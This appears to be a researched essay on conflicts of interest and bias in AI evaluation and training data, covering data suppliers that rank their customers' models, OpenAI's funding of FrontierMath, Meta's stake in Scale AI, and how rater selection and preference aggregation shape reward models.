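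Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, suggests that the effect of company sponsorship depends on the kind of study. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal experiments without company sponsorship reported larger benefits than sponsored ones. The sponsored experiments still reached favourable conclusions somewhat more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28 for the others), though chance could explain that gap. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* looked at studies of whether statins are worth their price and found that every company-sponsored one favoured the sponsor's drug.

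A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has a reason to want accurate results from animal studies of its drug. By the time it sponsors a study of the drug's value for money, it usually has a product to sell. Such a study also depends on many assumptions, such as how long the benefit lasts, and each leaves the researchers room for judgment.

### From drug trials to training data

Developers also often want accurate answers. Anthropic gains nothing when its model gives the wrong dose of fever medicine, and a doctor it pays to correct the dose pleases the company by being right. The drug evidence is more relevant to questions in which a developer has a stake, such as whether the law should restrict AI, whether training on copyrighted books is fair, or whether a rival's model is safer. Advice on a model's character also leaves much room for judgment, and no later measurement will show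 that the adviser was wrong.

Lundh and colleagues believe the standard checks missed a slant towards the sponsor in drug trials. Quality checks on training material may likewise miss a slant towards the developer. For example, an essay on AI regulation could pass review even if it left out the case for stricter rules.

The figures from drug trials, including the 1.27 ratio, can't be used to estimate how much paid advice makes a model favour its developer. Researchers could compare thousands of drug trials because most reports name their funders and trials in the same field resemble one another. Training examples usually reach the model without the writer's name or a list of the writer's other clients, and outsiders rarely see them.

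Researchers who run a drug trial publish their own conclusions, whereas advisers to an AI developer give theirs to a company that decides what to use. Anthropic can leave Navon's views out of the constitution without influencing his judgment. It can't control what he tells a newspaper, so an adviser's goodwill is more useful to the company when he speaks publicly than when he advises it privately.

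## Data suppliers that also test models or belong to a customer

A data supplier can have a conflict of interest as a company, whatever its staff think. Some suppliers sell training material to developers and also publish rankings of those developers' models. Meta owns 49% of the supplier Scale AI, whose largest customer used to be Meta's rival Google.

### Why suppliers publish rankings

Scores on public tests can be misleading because the questions are often on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them. Hidden questions avoid this problem, and data suppliers can readily produce them because they already have experts who can write hard questions and grade the answers. In 2024 Scale AI launched SEAL, a set of rankings based on hidden questions. Mercor has a test called APEX, made up of professional tasks from fields such as banking, law and medicine.

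Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was ranking their models. A supplier that wants to keep a customer has a reason to choose questions that the customer's models answer well. It may also have a reason to make its test hard for all models, because low scores can help it sell more training data.

Even a scrupulous supplier can favour its customers. Suppose one supplier's physicians think an answer about a feverish child should above all list the warning signs, while another's give most weight to advice on home care. Each supplier trains a customer's model with its own rubrics, and the same physicians then write the supplier's public test. In the earlier fever example, swapping the weights of these two criteria reversed the ranking of the answers, so each supplier can honestly report that its own customer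 has the better model.

### Two judges and two copies of one model

Bansal and Maini simulated this situation by using OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of one supplier's experts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. The two language models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, so Bansal and Maini treated them as equally competent.

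GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini fine-tuned one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy answered better. Each judge's recorded choices add up to 803.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
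|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

To measure a judge's self-bias, Bansal and Maini take the number of times it preferred the copy trained on its own answers and subtract the number of times the other judge preferred that copy. They then divide by the sum of the two numbers:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314)/(407 + 314) = 93/721 = 12.9%

Claude: (489 − 396)/(489 + 396) = 93/885 = 10.5%

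They conclude that both judges are biased towards their own copies, to different degrees. But both calculations use the same difference of 93 votes. Each judge had to choose one of two copies, so if GPT-4o's copy got 93 more votes from GPT-4o than from Claude, Claude's copy must have got 93 more from Claude than from GPT-4o. The two percentages differ only because Claude's copy received more votes overall, so its 93 is divided by a larger number.

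The figures therefore can't show which judge is biased. If an impartial panel had preferred GPT-4o's copy 407 times, Claude would account for the whole gap between the two judges. If the panel had preferred it 314 times, GPT-4o would account for the whole gap, and at 360 each judge would account for about half. The formula gives GPT-4o the higher bias score, but the raw counts might suggest that Claude is more biased, since it preferred its own copy 61% of the time and GPT-4o was almost evenly split.

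A gap of 93 is still too large to be chance, and it supports Bansal and Maini's general point that the ranking depends on the judge. They also converted the votes into Elo ratings, a points system from chess. GPT-4o's copy led by 1003 to 996 when GPT-4o was the judge, but trailed by 959 to 1040 when Claude was. For comparison, developers have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena.

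The experiment used no human raters, so it can't show how large the effect would be at a real supplier. Earlier research found that language models recognise and favour their own writing, but this may not hold for people. Hundreds of contributors will have more varied tastes than one model, though a supplier's style guide could make their judgments more alike. Bansal and Maini add that they did not see the effect in Scale's actual rankings at the time.

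A better experiment would have contributors from two suppliers write the training answers and judge the results. Raters who had worked for neither supplier would also judge the results, as an impartial panel.

### What Bansal and Maini propose

Bansal and Maini want companies that test models to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their business with developers. They also suggest internal barriers like those that keep a bank's departments from sharing information. Ideally, they say, the organisations that test models should be separate from those that help train them.

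A statement would help readers most if it gave amounts, because a supplier that earns 1% of its revenue from a developer has much less to lose by ranking that developer last than one that earns 20%. Internal barriers can keep test questions away from the sales staff, but the supplier would also have to keep raters who produced a customer's training material from judging that customer's models. Even that would not be enough in the fever example if every physician had learned the same house style.

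Fully separating testing from data supply would remove the supplier's conflict of interest, but someone would still have to pay for the tests. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act relies on such tests to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Public money could fund them, but so far the companies with the most money and interest in good tests have often been developers.

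### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI, which does not primarily sell training data, to build FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that tests OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI.

Under the agreement, which Epoch AI described in January 2025, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results. It could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors could not practise on them.

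The public first learned of OpenAI's role on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI had asked to disclose it before presenting FrontierMath in November, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, and The Decoder reports that the company used the result in its marketing. Readers of the o3 announcement did not know that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

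More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems to FrontierMath under confidentiality agreements, and they weren't supposed to email one another about the problems. A contractor who worked on the project complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most of the mathematicians had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in reply. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who the funder was and what it could see. Epoch AI later said that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu said it had told some of them this, without naming the company, but had not done so systematically. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch AI did not name it to contributors, but Epoch AI was responsible for leaving many of them unaware that any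 AI company was involved.

A mathematician who did not want to help any AI developer could have refused if she had known that one was involved, but one who advised Google or objected to OpenAI in particular would have needed to know which developer it was. Some commenters on LessWrong thought that contributors had joined to help warn the world about dangerous progress in AI, and would not have wanted to give a developer a target.

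### Training on a test and steering by it

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. A mathematician who had contributed doubted that a written promise would be much better, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. The problems would make good training material because each has a definite answer that a program can check. *First Proof* (2026), a paper on another mathematics test, notes that such answers make problems suitable for reinforcement learning.

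A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose it builds ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest FrontierMath score. The scores may help it choose a version that is better at mathematics, and its competitors don't have that information. But the winning score will also be partly luck. If all ten versions were expected to solve 25% of 300 problems, the best of them might score up to about 4 percentage points higher by chance. An OpenAI researcher denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all.

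The held-back solutions were supposed to settle such doubts, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote in January 2025 that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not verified the 25% figure, though he personally believed the score was legitimate.

The economist Paul Romer called the affair "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that the deal between OpenAI and Epoch AI undermines the conditions for trustworthy testing. They are right about the secrecy and the unequal access, but later results give little reason to think that OpenAI's scores came from having the answers.

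By early 2026 OpenAI had all 290 non-public problems in FrontierMath's main set, solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. But it solved 25% of the research-level problems OpenAI had and 55% of the ones OpenAI had never seen.

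Neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison would reveal large-scale memorisation, but with only 53 solutions held back in the main set, a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance. FrontierMath also contained many errors at the time, which made the comparison less reliable.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a score of 98% on the research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in the corrected set, two of them public. If the score covers the other 41, Astra missed only one. Epoch AI had held back 20 research-level problems and later removed seven faulty ones from the whole set, so at least 13 of the 20 should remain, and Astra must have solved nearly all of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account by a FrontierMath contributor, puts Anthropic's models only a little behind OpenAI's,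 even though Anthropic had no access to the private problems.

### Epoch AI's later tests

Epoch AI promised in 2025 to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. It has also changed who owns its tests. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner of Open Problems, a newer collection of questions that no mathematician has solved, and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions.

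Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the first version with a grant. In *FrontierMath*, its announcement of that version, Epoch AI committed to offering access on uniform terms and never exclusively. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, so Epoch AI still earns money from a company whose models it tests, though any competitor of OpenAI can now buy the same access.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test made up of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The problems and the code for running the test are public, which leaves little to sell. Nobody had the answers when the test began, so no funder could have seen them in advance. Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models tested solved none. This approach suits mathematics because a program can check a proof that nobody has seen before. It doesn't suit questions such as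 whether a new reply to a grieving widow is kind, which no program can settle.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its work on "superintelligence". Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow him.

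A supplier learns a lot about its customers' plans from the tasks they order. If Google ordered 5,000 tasks on Japanese tax law, Scale would know that Google's model was weak in that area and that Google was willing to pay to improve it, perhaps months before the new model appeared. Fortune (2025) reported concerns that the deal would let Meta see more of its rivals' AI development.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had paid it $150 million in 2024, about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google now planned to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Google was concerned about sharing strategic information with a supplier tied to Meta, according to R&D World. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too.

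OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the company would keep working with Scale, according to *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 16 June 2025). Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out. A spokesperson said that Scale had met only a small part of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had begun to reduce its reliance on Scale before Meta's investment, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Scale AI Work Following Startup’s Meta Deal*. If so, the deal may have sped up OpenAI's departure without causing it.

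The departures show that customers were worried, but they are not evidence that Scale gave Meta any secrets. Meta also had a financial reason to protect customers' secrets. If lost trust reduced Scale's $29 billion value by a tenth, Meta's stake would lose about $1.4 billion. That may not have been enough to reassure Google, since a rival's training plans could also be worth a great deal to a company trying to catch up.

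Meta's lack of voting rights in Scale limits its formal control of the company but does not restrict who can see customers' information. Wang took his knowledge of Scale's customers and their orders with him to Meta, and he stayed on as chairman of Scale's board. He has a duty to Scale to protect its customers' confidential information and a duty to Meta to help it compete with some of those customers, which the National Academies would call a conflict of obligation. He could stay out of any discussion of Meta's rivals, but that would severely restrict his role as chairman of a company that sells to AI developers.

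Scale's competitors also know their customers' plans. Surge, for example, works for several rival developers. It may handle their information carelessly or lose an employee to one of them, but it isn't half-owned by a customer, as Scale is.

### Scale AI since the deal

Scale has since won more business from governments and ordinary companies. The US Department of Defense signed a $99 million contract with it in August 2025 and a $100 million contract that September, according to Newsio (2025). A $500 million contract followed in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Scale AI wins $500m Pentagon contract* (2026).

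In August 2026 Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became chief executive of Scale AI. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, read the appointment as a sign that Scale was turning towards business software. Scale AI (2026) said in its announcement that its data business was also growing and that it supported model development at "many of the major frontier labs", which it did not name.

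At the start of December 2026, Meta still held its 49% stake, and Wang was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the Department of Defense and Meta as Scale customers. Of these, only Meta is a major developer of AI models. If Scale ranks Meta's models against those of OpenAI or Google, it is comparing a customer that owns nearly half of Scale with companies that moved to take their business elsewhere.

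## How raters' judgments are combined into one reward

Suppliers such as Scale also choose who rates a developer's models. That choice can change how a model behaves even if every rater is honest and the supplier has no stake in the result.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. Reply X encourages her to go, and reply Y encourages her to stay. Recent graduates (group A) prefer X to Y 90% of the time, while people who have looked after a sick parent (group B) prefer X only 20% of the time. If a share a of the comparisons comes from group A, the pooled preference for X is

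p = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a)

With 70% from group A, p is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. To predict that rate, the Bradley–Terry formula needs a gap between the two rewards of

r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80

where ln is the natural logarithm. Training therefore makes X more likely. With 40% from group A, p is 0.48 and the gap is −0.08, so training slightly favours Y. The preferred reply flips when group A's share falls below 3/7, or about 43%.

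This can happen without any rater changing their mind. If 1,000 raters each do the same number of comparisons, replacing 300 graduates with 300 carers is enough. The supplier might do that for reasons unrelated to values, such as the graduates going back to university.

A group's influence on the reward depends on its share of the comparisons, not its share of the raters. If graduates are 40% of the raters but work longer hours and supply 70% of the comparisons, the gap is still 0.80. A doctor who rates answers for ten hours a week has a quarter of the influence of someone who has no other income and so works forty hours at the same speed.

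### What the pooled reward hides

A gap of 0.80 could also come from raters who all lean slightly towards X and each choose it 69% of the time, in which case X would be a reasonable reply for everyone. In the example, X pleases one group and dismays the other, and the chatbot would do better to ask how ill the father is and who else could look after him. The reward model can't distinguish the two situations because its training data doesn't include who made each choice.

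*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to university. It asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

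Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 point of benefit by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of the students prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The comparisons record which answer each student prefers, but not how much she gains or loses.

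Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. Comparisons do rank the answers correctly if disagreement acts like random noise that affects every answer equally. A developer could instead ask raters how much each answer is worth to them, but this would give the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

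### More than two answers

When there are more than two answers, the pooled reward can favour an answer that loses a direct vote against another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer wins when compared with each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

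Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Votes against X | Votes against Y | Votes against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer X to Y. Y may be a good compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank X last. But if raters had not also seen Z, which nobody ranks first, X would have won. The choice of answers to compare can therefore change the result as much as the choice of raters.

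The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If more than a third of X's supporters pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y's count falls below 60% and X wins.

### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The data given to the model didn't show which standard the raters had used. In one version of the model, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. A developer could use a drop like this to detect that raters were applying different standards.

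The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and another version of the new model preferred it 32% of the time. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of the range of scores the new model predicted for it, the figure fell to 13%. Scored this way, the new model judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested only which answers the reward models preferred, and did not train a chatbot with them.

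Scoring answers by the low end of the range of raters' scores protects people who have a lot to lose, such as students who need the Pell Grant. It could also make a chatbot evasive. For example, almost any substantive answer about abortion will strongly displease some raters, so a vague one might score best.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models instead of one. They call the set "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that prefer one answer matches the share of raters who do. If 69% of raters prefer answer X, about seven in ten reward models should too. They measure error as the squared difference between the two shares, which here is (0.70 − 0.69)² = 0.0001. A single reward model that sides with the majority has an error of (1 − 0.69)² = 0.096.

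Researchers trained sets of up to eight reward models on each of four datasets. Sets of only two to four models matched the split among raters better than any single model that always picks a side could. That is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because an ordinary reward model also records the split in the gap between its scores. If 69% of raters prefer one answer, the model scores that answer 0.80 higher. The disagreement is lost later, when reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards the answer with the higher score.

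The developer therefore has to train a separate version of the chatbot with each reward model and decide which version answers. It could show the user several answers, let her choose a version, or pick one at random. If the version were picked at random, the chatbot would tell about seven women in ten to take the job abroad, whatever their fathers' condition. Showing both replies seems better here. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested questions.

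A calibrated set of reward models also reproduces any imbalance in recruitment. If the supplier cuts group A's share of raters from 70% to 40%, the share of reward models that score X higher falls from about seven in ten to about five in ten.

### Three roles for raters

How a developer should treat disagreement among its raters depends on which of Coyne's three roles they fill. In the role he calls extension, raters apply the developer's views. As evidence, they provide information about a fact or about what the public thinks. As authority, they decide on behalf of the public.

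| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check them | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Compare their answers with the developer's | As error, which the developer can correct |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Compare them with one another and with known facts | As a sign that someone is wrong |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Check the sample, not whether its members agree | As part of the result, so keep the proportions |
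| Authority | A random, representative group | Check that selection was fair and members understood the question | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

OpenAI used raters mainly to extend its researchers' own judgment when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense for that purpose, but it would defeat the purpose of recruiting a representative group, because the developer would be removing people for disagreeing with it.

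Huang and colleagues propose a method that assumes every comparison has a true preference and cuts the weight of contested comparisons by up to half. This suits questions of fact better than questions of value. If raters split because of a lasting difference in values, the method may wrongly treat the minority as unreliable.

A single rater has no authority in Coyne's sense. A group of raters can have authority only if the developer has agreed to follow its decisions and the group represents the public. Coyne warns that a developer might claim to have deferred to experts or the public while still choosing raters who agree with it and overruling those who don't. The developer would then appear to have passed on responsibility for harm while keeping most of the control.

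### A medicine dose and assisted dying

A paid paediatrician can give evidence about whether a dose of fever medicine is safe for a two-year-old, because that is a matter of fact. If five paediatricians judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. The gain is much smaller if they all rely on the same outdated guidance. The developer should also check for conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company that makes the medicine.

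Suppose a terminally ill woman who lives where assisted dying is legal asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to choose it. Part of a good answer is factual. For example, a lawyer can explain who qualifies under the law, and a palliative care doctor can give evidence about how well doctors can control her kind of pain.

Coyne rules out treating raters' judgments as evidence of the right answer where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Some philosophers would object that moral questions have true answers, and that people who have studied ethics for decades are more likely to know them. Even if these philosophers are right, the developer has no agreed way to tell which ethicists to trust. Taking the majority view helps only when each person is right more often than not. If five ethicists judge independently and each is right 40% of the time,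 the majority is right only 32% of the time.

The palliative care doctor could still work in the extension role. The developer might decide that its model should explain the law and the main moral arguments without recommending a choice, and pay her to grade answers by that standard. The developer would then be responsible for the policy.

A doctor's expertise does not give her authority over the answer. Even 500 doctors would not represent the public, since the group would leave out most patients, disabled people and clergy. She could serve on a randomly selected panel, but her vote would count the same as a bus driver's. Paying the panel need not be a problem, since courts pay jurors.

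A rater's role affects what counts as a conflict of interest. If she opposes assisted dying on religious grounds, that could bias the evidence she gives as an expert on pain control. On a representative panel, her religious view is part of what she is there to express, but a campaign group's payment for her vote would corrupt it.

Coyne recommends dividing a task like this into parts and assigning suitable raters to each. Doctors and lawyers could check the facts, a representative panel could decide whether the model should take a moral position, and the developer could choose the tone. He acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much each part counts when the judgments conflict.

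A factual question can also raise the issue of whether a model should answer at all. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. This would give the decision democratic support but let a majority withhold a well-established fact from everyone else.

### Raters who exaggerate

Suppose five raters score, from 0 to 10, how readily a chatbot should tell users to see a doctor. Their honest scores are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 5.4. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6.0, which is closer to the 7 she wants.

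The median, or middle score, is 5 in both cases. With the other four scores fixed, it stays at 5 whatever she reports. The median protects the result from exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far each score is from the middle, but for the same reason it gives no extra weight to people who have good reason to care strongly. In the Pell Grant example, the median student would rather not read about the grant.

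Raters can also exaggerate in preference comparisons, even though each comparison records only a choice. Across many similar pairs, a rater whose own scores for two answers differ by 1 point would, if honest, choose the answer she scored higher about 73% of the time. If she chooses it every time, her preference will seem much stronger than it is.

A rater can also pretend to dislike something. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two possible answers. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. A balanced answer has 0.5 points of each quality, while a clinical answer has 0.75 points of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1 point against 0.75.

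If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported value for the balanced answer drops from 0.5 to 0. The clinical answer then wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 points by lying, and the second rater loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing training method almost worthless to the group.

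### The cost of making lies useless

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to do better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, strategyproof methods give k raters at most 1/k of the average benefit they could have had, which is 1% for 100 raters.

The proof treats the training method as a voting rule. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. If the method always follows one rater out of 100, the other 99 may want the opposite. If it always chooses between the same two answers, both may be bad.

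The 1% figure is the worst case, which a developer should not normally expect. If all 100 raters want the same thing, following one of them also satisfies the other 99.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, then takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model behaviour that would do best if the medians were as unfavourable as the data plausibly allow. The upper limit on what a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when she does four times as many comparisons.

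The guarantees need strong assumptions. One is that the developer can adjust every feature of an answer independently. If it could, the model would give an answer with 0.75 points of detail and 0.5 points of warmth, and the two raters' preferences would not conflict. Another is that the median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows, which won't happen when a minority cares far more than the majority, as with the Pell Grant.

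The method also requires many comparisons from each rater. One term in its error bound grows with the number of raters, so doubling that number requires four times as many comparisons from each rater to keep the term constant. Many contributors won't stay that long; Katya's first project stopped after two days. The results are mathematical, and only a trial with real raters would show whether the method works in practice.

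### Taking a rating job for a cause

Even if the method for combining scores made lying useless, people who care about a cause could still change a model by taking rating jobs and scoring honestly. If two people whose honest scores are 10 join the five raters above, the median rises from 5 to 6.

A rater on a platform run by Google asked in a forum post, *Is it ethical to work in AI content evaluation*, whether to continue the work. The rater thought that helping models distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones might do good, but worried that improving models could contribute to an AI arms race. *Data collection for AI alignment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends that especially well-suited people become experts in collecting data for research on making AI systems act in line with human values and goals. It warns that this work could make things worse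 if done badly.

The best argument for taking a rating job to promote a cause is that the pool of raters is already unbalanced. If nearly all the raters in the job-abroad example are recent graduates, a woman who has nursed her father through a long illness would add a missing perspective just by answering honestly.

One rater usually has little influence on the reward. Suppose 1,000 raters do equal numbers of comparisons and are evenly split between answer X and another answer. If a rater who chose X half the time is replaced by one who always chooses it, support for X rises from 50% to 50.05%, and the gap between the two answers' rewards rises from 0 to 0.002. Replacing 100 raters in this way would raise support to 55% and the gap to 0.20. One person would have far more influence writing rubrics, since a single author may set all the weights.

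Whether a rater who wants to promote a cause is acting fairly depends on her role. If the developer hired her to apply its views, she breaks that agreement by substituting her own, and the developer may catch her by checking her ratings against its own answers. If her role is to give evidence, her cause does no harm as long as she reports what she believes is true. On a panel meant to be representative, people who join to promote a cause make the panel less representative even if they are honest.

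People with strong views can take rating jobs, and so can their opponents. If equal numbers join on both sides, their votes may cancel out, but people without strong views will make up a smaller share of the raters.

A group that thinks the rater pool leaves it out could instead ask the developer to recruit more people like its members. In the job-abroad example, replacing 300 of the 1,000 raters changes the reward gap by 0.88, and the developer would know why the new raters were there.

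## How the choice of raters and instructions changes a model

In theory, replacing a third of the raters can reverse which answer a reward model prefers, but experiments on real models have mostly found smaller effects. The raters' instructions also matter, as does what the model learned before raters saw its answers. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's position as built up in layers by its training text, its raters, the developer's written specification and whoever deploys it. A developer whose chatbot leans to one side has to work out which layer to change.

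### From InstructGPT to PRISM

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork to help train InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company chose people who did well on a test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and ability to spot harmful answers. These raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group who had not taken the test.

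OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The same contractor could therefore prefer one answer during training and a different one during testing, with no change in her own values.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 opinion-poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. It scored each match from 0 to 1. If everyone in a group picks the first of four ordered options and the model always picks the second, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which was only pretrained, with its text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback.

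| Political views of the group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that the later OpenAI model matched every group's views less well than the earlier one, but the fall was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. One reason is that the later model tended to give a single answer where people disagree. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, and few large groups of Americans are that unanimous about anyone. Models trained on human feedback had also moved towards the views of educated and wealthy people. The comparison can't separate the effect of the raters' own opinions from the effects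 of OpenAI's instructions or other differences between the models.

To separate the effect of the raters from that of the instructions, researchers needed to know who had made each judgment. Public collections of preference comparisons rarely include this information, but PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, does. It contains conversations with many models, the scores that people from 75 countries gave the answers, and details such as each person's age, religion and education.

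### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran the most direct experiment on rater groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

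The researchers then trained separate copies of seven open models on ratings from each of six groups: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. The two groups in each pair supplied equal numbers of ratings. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

Copies of a model scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity when trained on women's ratings than when trained on men's. They scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher when trained on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'. All three differences are statistically significant.

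Black raters had found the original answers 44% more emotionally aware than White raters had, which may explain the last result. Training on ratings from people who already find most answers considerate probably changes a model less. The result also depends on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if it and the experts happen to share liberal raters' taste, models trained on those raters' judgments will score higher, even though a conservative reader might find the other models just as considerate.

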